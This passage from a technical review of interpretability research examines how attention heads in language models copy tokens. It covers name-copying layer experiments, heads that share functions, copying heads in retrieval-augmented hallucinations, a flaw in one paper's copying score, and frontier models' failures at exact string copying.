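2. They put this vector into a prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name, ran the layers in the window, and saved the vector at the last position.
3. They put that second vector into a fresh run of the prompt without the name, at the end of the window, and let the model answer.

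Throughout, the other tokens could not attend to the name. With windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the model, the model never answered correctly. Its success rate was high for windows around layer 20, dropped near layer 24, and rose again towards the end. In the reverse experiment, blocking attention to the name in eight consecutive layers did the most harm in the same two regions and very little near layer 24. The researchers conclude that two groups of layers in the second half of the model are both sufficient and necessary.

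The word "sufficient" needs a qualification. The window experiment counted any name for the right person as a success, including "Albert" for "Einstein". The researchers had also excluded examples on which the model gave a wrong name when other tokens were blocked from attending to the right one. The result shows that late layers can retrieve the person, which is a weaker finding than showing that they copy the token.

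The model often couldn't copy the name when the researchers stopped the other tokens from attending to it, even though the last position could attend to it in every layer. Almost half of the answers used a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". These errors look much like the paraphrases that Llama-2 produced without its token copiers.

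Two of the five prompts also led to many wrong answers. One of them lists an apple, a mouse, a person and a flute and asks for the person's name. With "Nobel" as the name, the model answered "Mouse". In these two prompts, the last position had begun to attend much less to the name in late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its former strength, nearly all the answers named the right person again. Letting the other tokens attend to the name in just two layers, even layers as early as 5 and 6, also helped.

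The other tokens mostly help the last position find and use the name, and don't usually hold a copy of it themselves. When the last position could attend to them but not to the name, the model got almost every answer wrong. It did recover some names when they were followed by a description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", but a false description, or one as general as "a human", made little difference.

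### What this means for an account in single heads

If one of the heads around layer 20 copies names, its OV circuit may copy reliably, but in two of the prompts the amount of attention on the name depended on computation at other positions many layers earlier. Similarly, in GPT-2 Small, earlier heads direct the name movers to the right name. Where a head attends is still separate from what it writes in that model, but much of the computation needed for copying happens before the copying head acts.

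The other three prompts are harder to explain. Attention to the name hardly changed, but the model often produced a different name for the same person. Different heads may have taken over the copying. The researchers recorded only the highest attention that any head in a layer gave to the name, so a shift from a token copier to a concept copier in the same layer might not show up. Or the same heads may have attended as before, and later layers used their output differently.

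Evidence about layers can't distinguish between these explanations. A window of eight layers contains 256 heads and eight MLP layers, and the experiments don't show whether five or fifty of the heads do the copying. They also don't show whether the heads raise the logit of the name directly or pass on a representation that the MLP layers turn into a name. Measuring the token and concept copying scores of the heads in these layers, then removing each group of high-scoring heads on the same prompts, would help distinguish these possibilities. The findings also come from a single model and a few short prompts.

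### Functions spread over several heads

A list of copying heads is useful only if the model's functions divide up by head. But heads can also share a function, as in the toy models that spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 research note from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this kind of sharing in an 18-layer language model.

Researchers trained a second network with 100,000 features to reproduce what an attention layer does. Each feature responds to something at an earlier position and carries that information to later positions by writing a fixed vector there. Where the information goes depends on the feature's own weighted mixture of the attention patterns of all the heads in the layer. A feature might rely almost entirely on one head or combine five.

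The researchers then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same accuracy, this version typically needed two to four times as many features active at once. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Any restriction on a network is likely to make it somewhat worse, so worse results alone are weak evidence, but the size of the effect and the loss of clarity both suggest that many functions are spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues say the results moved them moderately toward that view.

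Induction fits the older picture better. Features that behave like induction rely mainly on heads the researchers had already identified as induction heads. Several features often use almost the same mixture of heads, as one would expect if a few heads move many kinds of information in the same way.

Copying involves more than one layer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each vector as a sum of a few features, on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the model's clearest induction heads. One autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same accuracy, so the heads in the two layers must carry a lot of related information.

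The note also gives evidence on whether copying is distinct from other patterns. A skip-trigram has to move only one direction in the residual stream, while general copying has to move many. The researchers grouped features that share a mixture of heads and found a smooth range of group sizes, with no gap separating copying from other patterns. If these were two distinct kinds of behaviour, there should be many small groups and a few large ones.

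These results are preliminary, and Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat them like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The results also concern how well a second network can describe the model. Showing that a copying function depends on several heads would still require removing those heads from the model, both together and separately.

### Copying from retrieved documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the prompt before the model answers. The model may still contradict a document that contains the right answer. If copying heads bring information from the document into the answer, their failure could cause the contradiction.

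*ReDeEP* tested this idea on Llama-2 7B, using answers that people had checked for such errors. It gave each head an external context score. For each token of an answer, it took the 10% of document tokens that the head attended to most and averaged their vectors from the model's last layer. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's last-layer vector. It is high when the head attends to parts of the document that resemble what the model is writing.

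Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher external context scores on truthful answers than on false ones. To find out whether copying heads stood out, the researchers also gave each head a copying score based on its weights. Across heads, this score had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap in external context score between truthful and false answers, and 0.46 with how closely the external context score tracked truthfulness from one answer to the next.

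These correlations are moderate. Squaring them gives 0.17 and 0.21, so the copying score accounts for about a fifth of the variation between heads. A head also affects its external context score only through its attention. The score compares document tokens with the answer at the model's final layer and does not measure the head's output.

### A copying score that ignores the sign

The copying score has a more serious problem. The researchers estimated the signs of M's eigenvalues from its trace and from Gershgorin's circle theorem, which says that every eigenvalue lies in at least one of a set of disks in the complex plane. Each row of the matrix gives one disk, centred on the row's diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries.

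The theorem gives tight bounds for the earlier example of a head that raises the attended word by 3 and the other word by 1. The head's matrix is [[3, 1], [1, 3]], so both disks have centre 3 and radius 1. The eigenvalues must therefore lie between 2 and 4, and they are exactly 2 and 4. For a real head, the disks are far too wide to be useful. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, off-diagonal entries with an average size of only 0.01 would give a radius of about 320.

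The researchers used the edges of the disks to count the outlier points. They ranked the heads twice, from fewest outliers to most and from largest *absolute value* of the trace to smallest. A head's copying score is the sum of its two ranks.

Taking the absolute value of the trace removes its sign, which is the only thing that distinguishes copying from suppression. Reversing every sign in the example gives [[−3, −1], [−1, −3]], a head that lowers the probability of the word it attends to. Its trace is −6 instead of 6 and its eigenvalue score is −1 instead of 1, but the absolute value of the trace is still 6. The disks are mirror images of the old ones, so the number of outliers is also the same. The paper's score, as described, therefore gives a perfect copying head and its exact opposite the same rank.

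The correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 may therefore cover all heads with a strong diagonal, whether they copy or suppress tokens. Elhelo and Geva found both kinds in large models.

### What the interventions show

The researchers also replaced the attention scores of the top 32 heads with random noise. This raised the model's loss on truthful answers significantly more than doing the same to nearby heads in the same layers. The result shows that the model needs the top heads to attend to the right places when it writes a correct answer. It doesn't show that these heads copy, because scrambling the attention of a head that usefully suppresses tokens would also raise the loss. The experiment also started from truthful answers, so it didn't test whether repairing these heads would have prevented a false one.

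In a further test of false answers, the researchers divided each document into passages and found the one that received the most attention while the model was writing the false part. They used GPT-4o to check whether that passage revealed the error, and it did in 77.5% of cases. The model had therefore usually attended to the right passage and still given the wrong answer.

The researchers infer that the model loses the information after the heads have found it. They suggest copy suppression as a possible reason but didn't test it, and there are other explanations. A head can attend to the right passage but the wrong word in it, or attend to the right word but write too little of it. Later layers can also outweigh what the head writes. The researchers found evidence for this last explanation, since late MLP layers changed the predictions more in false answers than in truthful ones.

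The method, which combines the scores of the selected heads and MLP layers, still detected false answers from Llama-2 7B with an AUC of 0.75 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier method and 0.5 for chance. The researchers also reduced errors by strengthening the selected heads and weakening the selected MLP layers whenever an error seemed likely. If some of those heads suppress what they attend to, strengthening them also strengthens the suppression, and choosing heads by the sign of the trace might work better.

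### Encouraging other heads to copy

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, built on this work but didn't limit the treatment to copying heads. They first located the middle-to-late layers where truthful and false answers begin to differ internally. In those layers, their method finds the tokens that receive the most attention and compares the value vector of every token with theirs. It then multiplies the attention on each token by

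w = α + (2 − 2α) σ(τ(S − 0.5))

Here S is the similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ controls how steeply σ rises. With α = 0.5, the factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Tokens get more weight if their value vectors resemble those of the most attended tokens, and less if they don't.

The table shows context recall, a measure of how well the answers reflect the supplied text, on six sets of questions:

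| Questions | Unmodified model | *ReDeEP* | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| NQ | 53.1 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| NewsQA | 60.3 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| SearchQA | 66.8 | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| SQuAD | 77.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 |

The gains over the unmodified model range from 1.3 to 14.2 points. In Shi and colleagues' own figures, one other method scores slightly higher on NQ and another scores slightly higher on TriviaQA, although they describe theirs as the best on all six sets. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4o, their method's answers beat the earlier method's in 56% to 61% of cases on the benchmark that *ReDeEP* used. Their method makes the model 15% to 17% slower, and they tested it only on Llama models.

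Although the method is described as encouraging copying, it changes only attention weights, not the OV circuits. Heads that copy will therefore copy more from the favoured tokens, while heads that suppress will suppress those tokens more. The better answers show that the combined effect of all the heads in these layers is helpful, but not that any head started to copy.

Neither study shows that failing copying heads cause false answers. The correlations compare heads by their average behaviour, and copying heads might score highly because of their layer or because they attend to content words. To test the causal claim, researchers would need to select heads with positive traces and measure how much each one raises the correct token's probability when the model answers falsely. They could then replace each head's contribution with its contribution on a matching truthful answer and see whether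 the error disappears.

### Frontier models and exact copying

Strong models can also fail at plain repetition. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. In one task, the models had to repeat a string of 128 to 4,095 units, made from two symbols. In another, they had to turn 200 to 500 measurements from a simulated physical experiment into a Python list.

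All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs became longer, often to well below 50%. The test counts an answer as wrong if it contains a single mistake, so a model could fail this often even if it copied each token very accurately. A model that copied each token correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would repeat a 1,000-token string perfectly in only 37% of attempts.

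The researchers switched off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini. The results therefore provide little evidence about what these models could do with more reasoning, or with a program to do the copying.

Both long inputs and repetition within the input caused errors. The researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols to a length of 1,000, then flipped some of the symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen made more mistakes when fewer symbols were flipped, which left the string more repetitive.

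One would expect a model that copies by induction to fail this way. In the string 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1, the sequence 0 1 1 occurs twice, followed first by 0 and then by 1. A head that matches the last three symbols attends to both continuations and raises the probability of both. To choose correctly, the model needs a longer match or information about its position in the string. In a nearly regular string, even long matches occur in many places.

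Wen and colleagues call this context-based copying and contrast it with position-based copying, in which the model keeps track of its place and reads the symbol at the corresponding place in the input. Position-based copying is always correct but hard to learn, because the distance back to the right symbol depends on the length of the string. They prove that a one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on relative positions can't copy every binary string of up to five symbols. Two layers are enough with rotary position encoding, the method most current models use. The difficulty must therefore be in learning the solution, since the architecture can represent it.

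They trained a small model on strings of up to 100 symbols and examined its attention patterns. Some heads in the first layer attended to the markers around the string, which would help the model keep track of its position. Others showed the diagonal pattern typical of matching. On a string that the model copied wrongly, the head in the last layer attended to the correct symbol and also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. The researchers conclude that the model mixes the two methods and has the weaknesses of both.

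They then changed the position encoding so that each token has a row and a column, with a new row after every line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each symbol is a fixed number of columns from its source, whatever the length of the string. They trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and then on copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. On a harder type of string at the 4K test length, the model with the new encoding was right 93% of the time, compared with 0% for the model with the ordinary encoding. The two models had similar scores on common-sense questions, at 46.8 and 45.9.

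The experiment shows that a different position encoding can remove much of the problem in models of that size. It is less certain whether the five commercial models fail for the same reason, because outside researchers can't inspect their attention heads. The effect of repetition is good evidence that matching contributes, but it doesn't show which heads do the matching or whether the error comes from where they attend or what they write.
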